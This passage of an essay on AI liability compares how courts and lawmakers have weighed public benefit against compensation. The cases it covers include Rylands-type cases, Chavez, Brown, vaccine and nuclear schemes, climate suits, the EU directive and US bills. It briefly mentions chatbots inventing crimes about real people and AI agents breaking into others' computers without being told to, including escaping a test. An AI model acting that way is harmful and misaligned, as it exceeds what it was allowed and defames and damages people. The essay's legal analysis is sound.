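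Later judges became wary of Moulton's phrase, "the general benefit of the community". In *Cambridge Water v. Eastern Counties Leather* (1993), solvent from a tannery had seeped into a borehole, and the water company spent nearly £1 million on a new supply. The trial judge had counted the tannery's jobs as a benefit to the community. Lord Goff disagreed, reasoning that an exception for anything that benefits the community would have no sensible limit. He considered storing chemicals in bulk almost a textbook case of non-natural use. In *Transco v. Stockport* (2003), Lord Bingham said that asking about the general benefit of the community gave little help and might cause confusion. He preferred to ask whether the defendant had done something quite out of the ordinary for that time and place.

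The victims still lost. The tannery paid nothing because nobody could have foreseen the pollution, and the council in *Transco* paid nothing because a water pipe serving a block of flats is an ordinary use of land. English courts had largely given up the public-benefit test by 2003, but that did not make businesses pay.

### Value to the community in American law

American lawyers adopted a similar test in 1977. Section 520 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts lists six factors for deciding whether an activity is dangerous enough for strict liability. Five concern how likely and how serious the harm is, whether care could prevent it, how common the activity is and whether it suits its surroundings. The last, factor (f), is whether the danger outweighs the activity's value to the community. The official commentary gives the example of a town that depends economically on its cement works. A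 court there may treat the works as normal despite the dust, so a householder with dust damage would have to prove that the company was careless.

An activity's value to the public shouldn't decide whether strict liability applies, since strict liability doesn't ban the activity, and a worthwhile activity can afford to pay for the harm it causes, as Bramwell saw. The Supreme Court of Oregon made a similar point in *Koos v. Roth* (1982), in which a farmer burned off his grass-seed field and the fire spread to his neighbour's land. The court said that the value of field burning might matter if somebody wanted to stop it, but the only issue was who should pay for the damage, and it held the farmer liable.

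The Restatement (Third), published in 2010, drops value to the community from the test. Strict liability then depends only on whether the activity creates a highly significant risk even when everyone takes care, and whether it is in common usage. But its commentary still gives public benefit some weight in deciding what counts as common usage. It treats gas mains as common because they reach most people's homes, even if only one company runs them in a town. It also describes strict liability as more appealing when an activity endangers outsiders and its benefits go to a few.

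That is probably an AI developer's best argument under American common law, which judges make case by case. Since more than half of working-age Americans use AI at least a little, a developer could say that chatbots are becoming like gas mains. The plumber could reply that he gets gas from a gas main but no benefit from a chatbot that invents crimes. No American court has yet decided between these arguments.

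### Bombs on a train

On 28 April 1973, eighteen railway wagons of bombs exploded in a yard near Roseville, California. The blasts injured about 350 people and damaged 5,500 buildings, mostly homes, according to the California State Railroad Museum's *Bradley (Carl) Collection, 1973*, an archive catalogue. The bombs belonged to the United States and were bound for Vietnam. The Southern Pacific railway was hauling them under a Navy contract.

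When residents sued, the railway argued that it shouldn't face strict liability because it had been performing a public duty and had no choice. A common carrier, a company that offers transport to the public, generally has to accept the freight that customers bring. This is a strong form of the public-benefit objection, because the public had demanded the activity as well as gained from it. Courts in other states had accepted this argument or something close to it. In 1914 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by the owner of a ship that a trainload of dynamite had destroyed. In 1953 West Virginia's highest court held that the owner of a dynamite truck that blew up was liable only if he had been careless, since the law allowed him to carry dynamite.

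In *Chavez v. Southern Pacific Transportation Co.* (1976), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected the argument that a railway required to carry bombs should be exempt from strict liability. Chief Judge Thomas MacBride had to predict what California's courts would do, and he found two reasons for strict liability in their decisions. The older was that, in fairness, someone who knowingly endangers others for his own purposes should pay when an accident happens. MacBride thought this reason might not apply to a railway that had to take the bombs, because the public had then created the danger.

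The newer reason was that a business can spread a loss that would ruin one person. A California court had used it in 1967 against Lockheed, whose rocket tests for the Air Force had shaken neighbouring property. MacBride thought it applied to Southern Pacific whether or not the railway could have refused the bombs, because either way the residents were defenceless and the railway could pass the cost on to the people who benefited.

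The railway's public duty was a good excuse on the narrow reading of the benefit-burden principle, but not on the wide reading, which treats broad public benefit as a reason to spread the cost widely.

The ruling only allowed the claims to go ahead, and the railway wasn't the only one to pay. The Carmichael Times' *Remembering the 1973 Roseville Bomb Explosion* (2025) says that Southern Pacific paid out $23 million for the damage. The museum's catalogue gives the same figure for all the losses, including the railway's own wagons and track, and is probably more accurate. Southern Pacific also sued the government, and in *Southern Pacific Transp. Co. v. United States* (1979) MacBride was still hearing that dispute six years after the explosion. According to *Railroad train fires and munition explosions*, the litigation cost the government millions. Taxpayers, on whose behalf the Navy was shipping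 the bombs, therefore bore part of the cost.

*Chavez* is a minority view. Both later Restatements keep an exception for people the law requires to carry on a dangerous activity, so residents in many other states would have had to prove carelessness. But the exception would not protect an AI company, because no law requires a developer to release a chatbot.

### Prescription drugs

Twelve years after *Chavez*, California's highest court cited public benefit in limiting the claims of people injured by medicines. The plaintiffs were daughters of women who had taken DES, a synthetic hormone prescribed to prevent miscarriage, and they said the drug had harmed them in the womb. The Los Angeles Times' *High Court Sharply Limits Liability of Drug Makers* described them as 69 cancer victims. They wanted the manufacturers to pay for a badly designed drug without proof of carelessness, as makers of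 other defective products had to.

The Supreme Court of California, in *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), agreed that the usual reasons for strict liability could apply to drugs, since patients can't protect themselves from hidden dangers and manufacturers can buy insurance and add its cost to the price. But Justice Stanley Mosk wrote for a unanimous court that drugs differ from products such as lawnmowers and perfume, which make work easier or give pleasure. People may need a drug to stay alive, and some drugs will always harm some of the people who take them. He feared that strict liability would discourage research, keep useful drugs off the market and raise prices beyond the reach of the patients who needed them most.

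Mosk had evidence that lawsuits can drive up prices and drive out products. The price of one dose of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough rose from 11 cents in 1982 to $11.40 in 1986, of which $8 went into a reserve for lawsuits. The number of suits had grown from one in 1978 to 219 in 1985. The maker of the only anti-nausea drug for pregnant women withdrew it because insurance cost almost as much as the drug earned. But as Mosk acknowledged, all this happened while nearly every state was using a negligence rule for drugs. It is therefore much weaker evidence that strict liability would have made things worse, or that refusing it would solve the problem.

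Mosk admitted that it seemed unjust to give the makers of thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, the same protection as the makers of penicillin. A lower court had tried to avoid this by having the trial judge decide, drug by drug, whether the benefit had been exceptionally important. Mosk rejected that approach because judges might disagree about the same drug, and a company starting its research couldn't know which rule would apply many years later.

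The result was hard on the plaintiffs, who lost their strict liability claim because other drugs, such as penicillin, had helped other people. DES had probably brought their mothers no benefit, since a trial at the University of Chicago had found in 1953 that it did not prevent miscarriages.

After the ruling, patients could still recover if they showed negligence or a failure to warn of a known risk, according to Brodie's *Products Liability*. In *Carlin v. Superior Court*, the same court later described failure to warn as a form of strict liability, covering risks that science could have discovered as well as those the company knew about. Women who could not identify the maker of their mothers' pills could still sue the main manufacturers together, but each company owed damages only in proportion to its share of the market. If companies with a tenth of the market had closed, a woman with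 $1 million of losses would recover at most $900,000.

A developer whose AI system helps doctors treat cancer could make good use of *Brown*. The case is much less useful to the developer of a general chatbot, which people mostly use to make work easier or for pleasure, like the lawnmower and perfume in Mosk's examples.

### A tax on every dose

Congress had already responded to the vaccine shortage in a different way by the time the court decided *Brown*. In 1986 it limited the manufacturers' liability, but it replaced the lost claims with payments from a fund. Vaccines are the best case for the public-benefit objection because they stop diseases from spreading, which protects even people who never take them.

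The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program began in 1988. A family with an injured child must apply to it before suing the manufacturer, but doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. An official table lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon they must appear. If a child's injury fits the table, the program presumes that the vaccine caused it. Otherwise, the family has to prove the connection. The money comes from a tax of 75 cents on each dose for each disease it prevents, so a measles, mumps and rubella injection is taxed $2.25.

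By 2025 the US vaccine injury compensation programme had spent about $5.4 billion, including lawyers' fees, on roughly 12,000 successful claims out of more than 28,000, or about $450,000 per successful claim. Officials say it compensates about one person for every million doses distributed. A million doses bring in at least $750,000 in tax. At those rates the fund takes in more than it pays out, and its balance had passed $4 billion.

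Families gave up a lot in return. The programme pays at most $250,000 for pain and suffering and $250,000 for a death, and Congress has not raised those limits since 1986, although prices have nearly tripled. Most claims must be filed within three years of the first symptom. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), a girl developed seizures after a vaccination in 1992, and her family applied a month after officials had removed her condition from the programme's injury table. The programme rejected her claim, and the US Supreme Court then held that the 1986 law also barred her from suing the manufacturer over the vaccine's design, so she received no compensation from either.

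That power over the table makes the programme depend on who runs the government. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a long-standing critic of vaccines, said in July 2025 that the programme was broken and that he would fix it. Adding injuries to the table would help more families, but it could also drain the fund if the evidence for them is weak.

Victims may get little when lawmakers limit liability without arranging decent compensation. A second American scheme, the emergency programme that covers Covid-19 vaccines, has no judge, pays nothing for pain and suffering and gives people one year to apply. By the middle of 2025 people had filed about 14,000 Covid claims, and the programme had paid a few dozen.

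### Nuclear power

Electricity companies told Congress in the 1950s that they would not build nuclear power stations if a single accident could bankrupt them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited their liability, and Congress has renewed it repeatedly, most recently in 2024 for another forty years.

The Act makes the industry pay in two layers. The owner of each site buys $500 million of private insurance. If claims exceed that, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, plus 5 per cent for legal costs. With about 95 reactors, the two layers come to roughly $16 billion. No operator has to pay more than about $25 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full sum could take more than six years. Above the limit, the Act commits Congress to do whatever is necessary to compensate the public, but a future Congress would have to vote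 for the money.

In return, victims of a serious accident get something close to strict liability, because operators have to give up the defence that they were careful. That applies only if the regulator declares the accident an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", which it declined to do after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers still spent about $71 million on that accident, including the living costs of families who evacuated. About 2,000 people who said radiation had made them ill won nothing in court because they couldn't prove the connection.

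In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), people living near two planned nuclear power stations challenged the liability limit, which was then $560 million. The Supreme Court upheld it, partly because encouraging nuclear power was a legitimate reason for a limit and partly because the Act gave victims a reasonable substitute for the lawsuits it restricted.

Whether $16 billion is enough depends on the size of the accident. Japan puts no limit on what a nuclear operator owes, and by 2025 the owner of the Fukushima plant had paid over 10 trillion yen, or roughly $70 billion, to people and businesses harmed by the 2011 disaster. If an American accident led to claims that large, the industry's money would cover about 23 percent of them. Taxpayers would have to pay the rest, or the victims would go without it.

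### The fuel that everyone burned

The public-benefit objection is stronger for fossil fuels, because the people who benefit from them also help cause the damage. In 2017, Oakland and San Francisco sued five oil companies, asking them to pay into a fund for protection against sea level rise. Judge William Alsup dismissed the suits in June 2018. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Amended Complaints*, he accepted that burning fossil fuels had warmed the planet. But he also weighed the harm against the benefits of the industrial revolution, in a passage quoted in *Kivalina and AEP Strike Again*, a note on the case by the law firm Goldberg Segalla. He wrote that everybody had benefited, and asked whether it was fair to blame "those who supplied what we demanded".

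Alsup's legal reasons for dismissing the case were different. The environmental lawyer Jaffe (2018) explains that the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, had displaced claims over emissions in the United States, and that American courts couldn't deal with sales abroad. Alsup left the problem to "the legislative and executive branches", as quoted in LSU Law's *Judge dismisses City of Oakland climate case based on nuisance* (2018). His remarks about fairness have outlasted the decision. A federal appeals court ruled in 2020 that the case probably belonged in a state court, and a federal judge sent it back there in October 2022, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *City of Oakland v. BP p.l.c*.

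If everyone who used oil shares the responsibility, Oakland's taxpayers should pay part of the cost of a sea wall, but Alsup's dismissal left them to pay all of it. If the suppliers paid, users would still bear some of the cost through higher fuel prices. Suppose the wall costs $500 million and the five companies together sell 3.5 billion barrels of oil a year. Recovering the whole cost in one year would add about a third of a cent to the price of a gallon. Today's drivers would be paying for oil their grandparents burned, but so would today's taxpayers if the city paid for the wall.

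The cost becomes alarming only if many governments sue, since a thousand such walls would add about $3.40 a gallon for a year. This worry came up at the US Supreme Court in October 2026, when it heard a case that the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, had brought against ExxonMobil and Suncor in 2018. *Will Boulder's climate lawsuit proceed?* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that Chief Justice John Roberts expected a municipality in every state to copy Boulder's complaint if Boulder won. The companies' lawyer told the justices that 90,000 municipalities could end up making energy policy through juries, according to *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* (Aspen Public Radio, 2026).

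Boulder's lawyer answered that the city wanted the companies to bear part of the cost of their activities and wasn't trying to reduce emissions. The city also accused them of misleading the public about the danger. That accusation is the best reply to Alsup, because people who were misled into buying petrol can't easily share the blame. Justice Elena Kagan compared the climate suits to those against tobacco companies and opioid makers, which also sold people something they wanted.

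The Supreme Court may not decide any of this. National Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder County* reports that several justices asked whether the case had reached them too early, since no trial has taken place. CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit* reports that Justice Samuel Alito has withdrawn from the case and that a 4–4 tie would let Boulder's suit proceed. A broad ruling for the companies could end more than two dozen similar suits.

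The court had still not ruled by 20 November, when *How 3 Pending Cases May Reshape State GHG Liability Rules* (Andrée, Christensen and Paul, 2026) noted that two federal courts had recently struck down a New York law charging oil companies for climate damage. Four days later, an appeals court official in Washington state refused the oil companies an early appeal in a suit by two Native American tribes (Adlin, 2026, *Oil Titans Lose Quick Appeal Bid In Wash. Tribal Climate Case*). The companies had won some delays and dismissals, and Boulder had waited eight years for a trial.

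### Europe treats software as a product

The European Union has gone further than American courts in making AI companies pay without proof of fault. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into their own laws. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. If the technology is too complicated for her to prove the defect or its role in the harm, a court can presume it when the evidence makes it likely. The maker can't avoid liability through its terms of use, as OpenAI tried to do in America with its $100 cap.

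The directive's preamble justifies liability without fault as the way to divide the risks of modern technology fairly. Lawmakers did accept the benefit argument in one place, exempting free and open-source software developed or supplied outside any business so as not to hold back research and innovation.

Suppose a health chatbot tells a man in Lyon to stop taking his heart medicine and he has a stroke. If the chatbot was defective, its developer owes him compensation, however useful it has been to other patients. The developer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though an EU member state can remove that defence.

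The plumber and the bookkeeper would get nothing under the directive, which covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and the loss of private data, but not lost work or a damaged reputation on their own. Hugging Face couldn't use it either, because only individuals can claim. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to prove fault in cases outside these limits, but in February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

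### American bills to limit developers' liability

In June 2025 Cynthia Lummis, a Republican senator from Wyoming, introduced the RISE (Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise) Act. It would protect developers when their system makes a mistake while a professional, such as a doctor, lawyer or engineer, is using it to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish what the system is designed to do and where it is known to fail, and keep that information up to date. Lummis said that clear rules would encourage innovation and that professionals, who know their own field, should remain responsible for the tools they choose. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, which had not voted on it by the end of 2025.

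The RISE Act resembles *Brown* in that the company warns the professional, who looks after the patient. But a drug maker is still liable for carelessness, while a developer under the bill would be liable only for recklessness, fraud or other deliberate misconduct. Suppose a developer carelessly releases a tool without knowing that it misreads some scans, and a radiologist reasonably relies on it and misses a tumour. The patient could not sue the developer for carelessness, and the radiologist would have done nothing wrong, so the patient would bear the whole loss.

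The Illinois bill that OpenAI supported, SB 3444, is more drastic, though experts thought in April that it was unlikely to pass. A merely careless developer with a published safety plan would have to pay for an accident that killed 99 people but would owe nothing for one that killed 100. Limiting liability for disasters may be reasonable because no insurer covers unlimited losses, which is also the reason for the Price-Anderson Act. But the nuclear industry had to provide a $16 billion fund in exchange for its limit. The Illinois bill would require developers to publish a safety plan but would not provide a fund for victims.

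Other lawmakers want to move in the opposite direction. In September 2025, before the House draft of October 2026, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defective ones in federal court.

| Activity | Benefit claimed | Who paid the victim | What victims gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plumbing and industry in England (*Rickards* to *Transco*) | services and jobs for the community | nobody | strict liability |
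| Cement works and similar plants (Restatement (Second), § 520(f)) | the town's prosperity | nobody, unless the victim proves carelessness | strict liability, where a court gives this factor enough weight |
| Hauling bombs by rail (*Chavez*) | a public duty to carry freight | the railway, and in part the government | nothing |
| Prescription drugs in California (*Brown*) | new and affordable medicines | the manufacturer, if careless or if it failed to warn | strict liability for a drug's design |
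| Childhood vaccines in the US | protection from disease, including for the unvaccinated | a fund that a tax on each dose pays for | suits over design; more than $250,000 for pain and suffering |
| Nuclear power in the US | electricity | the operator's insurer, then all operators together | a guaranteed right to anything above about $16 billion |
| Fossil fuels (*Oakland*, *Boulder*) | modern industry and transport | nobody so far | nothing final; years of delay |
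| Software and AI in the EU (2024 directive) | innovation, as a reason to exempt non-commercial open-source software | the manufacturer, if the product is defective | nothing, but the directive omits lost work and reputation |
| AI that professionals use (RISE Act, proposed) | innovation and better professional services | the professional, if careless | claims against a merely careless developer |
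| The most capable AI models (Illinois SB 3444, proposed) | access to the technology | nobody, for disasters that were not reckless or intentional | claims against the developer for the largest disasters |

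## If everyone gains, who should pay for the harm?

Congress protected vaccine makers, and California's highest court protected drug makers, because they feared that lawsuits would drive useful products off the market. The deterrence argument about AI is based on the same fear, and a hypothetical example shows that the fear can be justified.

Suppose an AI service produces $100 million of value a year. The developer collects $20 million of it, and the rest goes to users and other people. The service costs $10 million to run and does $15 million of harm to outsiders in an average year. Society is $75 million better off (100 − 10 − 15), but a developer that pays for all the harm loses $5 million (20 − 10 − 15) and closes the service.

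If the harm is $120 million, society has a net loss of $30 million a year. But a developer that owes nothing for the harm still earns its $10 million and keeps operating.

| | Harm of $15 million | Harm of $120 million |
|---|---|---|
| Society, if the service runs | gains $75 million | loses $30 million |
| Developer that pays for none of the harm | gains $10 million and continues | gains $10 million and continues |
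| Developer that pays for all of it | loses $5 million and stops | loses $110 million and stops |

The service is worth running as long as the harm is below $90 million, but a developer that pays for the harm will run it only if the harm is below $10 million. Under strict liability, the developer will therefore close a worthwhile service when the harm is between those figures. Without liability, the developer will keep the service open even when the harm is above $90 million. The same is true under a negligence rule if the developer takes reasonable care.

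Bramwell thought that people running a worthwhile activity could always afford to pay for the damage it did. In the example, the service produces enough value to pay for $15 million of harm several times over, but the developer doesn't have the money. If the developer could raise another $6 million from customers, the service would stay open and the victims would be compensated. So the deterrence argument depends on who receives the other $80 million, and whether the developer can charge them.

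### When should strict liability apply?

Keith Hylton, a law professor at Boston University, argues in *A Positive Theory of Strict Liability* (2008) that the choice between strict liability and negligence depends partly on whether people impose similar risks on each other, a factor Fletcher also uses, and partly on how much outsiders gain from the activity. In *Nuisance* (2014), Hylton concludes that strict liability is desirable only when the harm to outsiders substantially exceeds the benefit to them.

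His argument is about how large an activity should grow. A business expands until serving one more customer would cost as much as that customer brings in. Strict liability adds the cost of harm to outsiders to the business's expenses, so the business stays smaller. That is an improvement if outsiders only suffer from the activity, but if they also gain from it, the business may end up too small.

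A numerical example illustrates the point Hylton makes with a diagram. Suppose a developer with q million users earns $(100 − q) a year from the next user and spends $q serving that user. It stops growing at 50 million users, where both sums are $50. Each user also causes $20 of harm and $4 of benefit to outsiders. The best size for society is 42 million users, where $58 of earnings and $4 of benefit equal $42 of cost and $20 of harm. Strict liability would hold the developer to 40 million, which is close, while negligence would let it reach 50 million. If each user instead caused $10 of harm and $10 of benefit, the best size would be 50 million, but strict liability would hold the developer to 45 million.

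In this example, harm to outsiders seems to "substantially" exceed the benefit to them only when it is more than twice as large. When earnings and costs change linearly, as they do here, strict liability comes closer to the best size than negligence does only above that point. At $15 of harm and $10 of benefit, negligence still does better.

Hylton thinks courts follow roughly this logic. Someone who keeps a lion in his garden exposes the neighbours to great danger and gives them almost no benefit, so he pays for any injury it causes, however careful he was. A fire station wakes its neighbours with sirens but also protects them, and a New Jersey court refused in 1978 to treat the noise as a nuisance. *The Domain of Torts* makes the broader claim that American accident law has separate private and public modes, and that the type of benefit the defendant sought determines which applies.

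Under Hylton's theory, the plumber's own loss hardly matters, because the theory compares average harms and benefits. Even a severely injured person has no nuisance claim if the activity's typical harm does not far exceed its typical benefit, although she may still be able to prove carelessness. The theory concerns how much of an activity society should have and does not settle whether the people injured by that activity should go uncompensated.

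Applying the theory to AI requires estimating the gains to outsiders, and legal scholars disagree about their size. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, says developers and their customers largely capture the benefits of better AI, while most of the risk falls on others. Ramakrishnan thinks a technology with so many uses is especially likely to help people who never pay for it, as computers and the internet did. The $183 billion of measured surplus went to users rather than outsiders, so it does not settle this disagreement.

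The answer probably also differs between systems. A tool that helps doctors diagnose rare diseases may well benefit many people who don't pay the developer, but an agent that breaks out of a test and into a hospital's computers benefits no outsider by doing so.

Hylton's example of a malarial pond suggests how a court could treat ordinary and unusual harm differently. The ordinary benefits of storing water roughly balance a pond's ordinary dangers, so the owner is not strictly liable if somebody drives a car into it, but is strictly liable if it gives people malaria. Suppose that each of the developer's users causes $10 of ordinary harm, $20 of unusual harm and $10 of benefit to outsiders. The best size is then 40 million users. Strict liability for all the harm would limit the developer to 35 million, while strict liability for the unusual harm alone would bring it to 40 million.

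Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could separate unusual dangers from ordinary ones in AI. A model that can attack a power grid by itself looks abnormally dangerous, but he asks how a court should classify a model that finds weaknesses in complicated code, or in simple code. The same ability may also help defend the grid. His objection is strong when a criminal misuses a general skill, but much weaker when a developer's own agent breaks into somebody's computer without being told to, as happened repeatedly in 2026.

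### Can governments reward the benefits separately?

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that AI's benefits are a poor reason to excuse developers from paying for its harms. If AI benefits people who don't pay for it, governments can give developers grants, tax credits or prizes and still make them pay for all the damage. He points out that excusing developers from damages is also a subsidy, but a badly targeted one, because it gives the most help to the developer whose systems do the most harm.

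If the government in the first example paid the developer $80 million for the value that went to others, and charged it for all the harm, the developer's gain or loss would equal society's. The developer would earn $75 million if the harm were $15 million and lose $30 million if it were $120 million, so it would keep the service open in the first case and close it in the second. Any grant between $5 million and $110 million would lead to the same choices, so the government would not need the exact figure.

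Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School and an influential defender of strict liability, argues that it leads people to limit how much they engage in risky activities, because they must pay for any harm (Shavell 2024). Ramakrishnan quotes an earlier article in which Shavell says that combining strict liability with subsidies is, in principle, the right response to activities that benefit outsiders.

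Ramakrishnan answers that a grant affects the wrong decision. A developer decides whether to release a model, but it also decides how the model should respond to millions of particular requests. Suppose people ask for a kind of code that is usually harmless but occasionally useful to criminals. Each answer is worth $1 to the user, earns the developer 2 cents and carries 10 cents of expected harm to others. Under strict liability the developer does better by refusing, although each answer would bring society a net gain of 92 cents, counting the developer's income. A large general grant doesn't change that, because the developer keeps it whether or not the model answers. Only a payment of more than 8 cents for each useful answer would make answering worthwhile for the developer, and no government could set such payments for every sort of question.

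That is the best argument against making developers pay for every misuse of their models. It does not apply to the bookkeeper and the plumber, because no user gains from a false story a chatbot invents about a real person. Ramakrishnan thinks that when a model clearly malfunctions, courts should let the jury find carelessness without further proof. He also wants negligence law to cover financial and emotional harm when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. If a court treated the invented crimes that way, the plumber would have a good chance of winning under Ramakrishnan's rule as well as Weil's.

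Courts could also reward people who create benefits by making the recipients pay. In Cooter and Porat's example, a woman spends $15 on a garden that adds $10 to the value of her house and $2 to each of five neighbours' houses. If a court made each neighbour contribute $1.50, in proportion to the gain, the garden would be worth planting. But Cooter and Porat think courts are mostly right not to order such payments. If a business needed the consent of everyone it might harm, any one of them could block it by demanding a huge sum, whereas neighbours who refuse to pay for a garden only make gardens rarer. Because millions of people each gain a little from AI, a subsidy from taxes would be much cheaper than lawsuits.

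Safety research is a good candidate for a public subsidy. Once a company finds a way to stop models from inventing facts, its rivals can copy the method, so the company has too little reason to look for one. Weil recommends prizes and other public support for this work, because liability alone won't produce enough of it.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025) instead appeals to history, pointing out that many innovative American industries have had limited liability, including Covid-19 vaccines, SpaceX rocket launches, mobile phone towers and software. The pattern is real, but it does not show that the limits caused the innovation. The American government also paid in advance for hundreds of millions of doses of Covid vaccine, which is the kind of separate reward that Weil wants. Rocket companies must carry up to $500 million of insurance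 against harm to the public before the government offers to cover anything more.

### Fairness to the person who was hurt

A rule that gets the size of an industry right can still leave the plumber without compensation, and Keating's case for enterprise liability starts from his situation. *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability* (Keating 1997) defends this form of liability on grounds of fairness rather than economics. *Distributive and Corrective Justice in the Tort Law of Accidents* (Keating 2000) adds that the burden should ideally be proportional to the benefit, and that concentrating it on a handful of people is unfair when the benefits are widely dispersed.

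He reaches this conclusion by asking what free and equal people would agree to. Everyone wants both the freedom to do useful things that carry some danger and safety from other people's dangerous activities. A small price rise barely limits anyone's freedom, while an uncompensated injury can ruin a life, so reasonable people would choose the price rise. Their choice is a justification for the wide reading of the benefit-burden principle.

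One of Keating's main cases, *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), involved the Coast Guard, which benefits nearly everyone. A sailor came back drunk from shore leave and opened the valves of the dry dock that held his ship, and the dock partly sank. The government had to pay the dock's owner. Judge Henry Friendly wrote that an enterprise "cannot justly disclaim responsibility for accidents" that are characteristic of its activities, and drunken sailors are a characteristic risk of shore leave. The dock's owner also benefited from the safer seas the Coast Guard provides, but nobody treated that benefit as compensation for the damage.

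Keating's critics object that he misdescribes what happened to the victim. On his account, the Coast Guard did nothing wrong by granting shore leave, and wrongs the dock's owner only if it refuses to pay. They think the owner had a right not to have his dock sunk, and that the Coast Guard violated that right even if it could not have supervised the sailor better. They add that if an industry, its customers and perhaps the victim all benefit from an activity, that may explain why the whole group should share the cost, but not why one company should pay it all.

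The critics also start from the public-benefit objection, but they draw the opposite conclusion, that the company should pay because it did the harm, whoever profited. A developer that published a false claim that the plumber had committed a crime would owe him money even if it had made no profit and he had gained a great deal from AI. The compensation claim then no longer depends on the benefit-burden principle, but the critics have to defend the surprising idea that people can violate a duty they could not have fulfilled.

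They also value lawsuits because a victim who sues can make the company answer for what it did, which a payment from a distant fund doesn't let her do. Their view can be combined with Keating's. The developer pays the plumber because it harmed him, and then spreads the cost because many people benefit.

### Comparing four payers

Making the developer pay gives it a direct incentive to prevent harm. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* points out that negligence law gives a weaker incentive even when courts apply it perfectly, as Abbas's drilling company showed. However, the developer can pay only if it has the money. A company that fears lawsuits may also avoid investigating its own systems, or keep quiet about what it finds. Ramakrishnan considers this problem serious enough to require government inspection under any liability rule.

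Users can pay through higher prices. In 1897 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, whom Keating quotes, observed that the cost of industrial accidents "sooner or later goes into the price paid by the public". But if one developer has to pay a large judgment, it can't simply charge more, because its customers would move to a rival. Prices cover only the harm that every developer expects to pay for, usually through insurance premiums. A careful developer with low premiums can undercut a careless one, so spreading the cost through prices doesn't remove the incentive to take care.

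In the March 2026 survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 74.5 per cent of chatbot users paid nothing, which limits how far developers can spread the cost of harm through prices. If AI did $10 billion of harm a year in the United States, the cost would be about $87 for each of the 115 million American users, but about $340 for each of the 29 million who pay. That is $28 a month, more than many subscriptions cost. Advertising doesn't help much either, because advertisers pay for attention and won't pay more when a developer's damages rise.

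Businesses provide much of the industry's revenue, though, and they could bear more of the cost. Anthropic and OpenAI together take in about $108 billion a year at their third-quarter 2026 pace, so recovering the whole $10 billion from their customers would mean raising prices by about 9 per cent. That increase would be unwelcome, but it would hardly shut down the industry.

An industry levy would put money into a fund for victims, as the tax on each vaccine dose does. A 2 per cent levy on those two developers alone would raise about $2.2 billion a year, enough to give 360,000 people $6,000 each. A fund can pay when a developer has gone bankrupt, or when nobody can tell whose model caused the damage. But a flat levy gives a developer little reason to be careful. If a developer earns a tenth of the industry's revenue and its carelessness costs the fund $100 million, its levy rises by only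 $10 million, so it won't spend $50 million to prevent the harm. To avoid this, the fund could charge higher rates to developers with worse records, as American insurers do with employers whose workers are often injured, or sue the careless developer to get its money back.

A levy can also work across borders. More than 120 countries belong to an international scheme that compensates victims of oil spills from tankers. The ship's owner, who must carry insurance, pays first, usually without proof of fault. If that isn't enough, a fund pays up to a further limit. Companies that receive large quantities of oil by sea pay into the fund, so the industry that wants the oil helps to compensate people such as fishermen in any member country where it washes up. The scheme's main weakness is the limit, which is below $300 million for most spills. After the *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, victims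 could at first collect only 15 per cent of their proven losses.

If taxpayers paid, victims could get money without finding a defendant who could afford to compensate them. New Zealand has covered accidental injuries since 1974, regardless of fault, for visitors as well as residents. Ramakrishnan sees a case for a government scheme for AI injuries if AI causes widespread unemployment, but he doubts that it should cover only AI. With taxpayers paying, the developer would have almost no financial reason to take care. The cost would also fall on the wrong people by Keating's standard. If American adults split $10 billion a year equally, the plumber would pay about $37 a year for damage done by chatbots he has never used.

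| Payer | Incentive to take care | Certainty of payment | Reach to foreigners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | strong, up to what it can afford to lose | good for provable claims that a large company can afford; poor if it is bankrupt | weak where the developer has no property |
| Users, through prices | good if careless developers pay higher premiums | as for the developer, which has to pay first | as for the developer |
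| Industry levy | weak if flat, better if the rate follows each developer's record | good up to the fund's limit, even without a solvent defendant | good if countries agree a treaty, as for oil spills |
| Taxpayers | almost none | good while lawmakers keep providing the money | usually only people in the country that pays |

The developer should therefore pay first, because making any of the other three pay first would give it less reason to take care, and it can then recover what it can from customers. A levy on the industry should come next, before taxpayer money, because the industry created the danger. Small developers would find it hard to pay first. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, replies to Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, who argues that differing state liability rules would put smaller companies at a disadvantage. But victims most need a company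 to have insurance when it is too small to pay for the harm it does.

### Disasters too large to pay for

None of the four could pay for the worst disasters. Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.5 trillion in November 2026, but the company couldn't have sold them for that much if one of its models had helped kill a million people. Insurance has limits too. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, held roughly $750 billion of capital in 2025, and they need it for hurricanes and earthquakes. Several American insurers asked regulators that year for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies.

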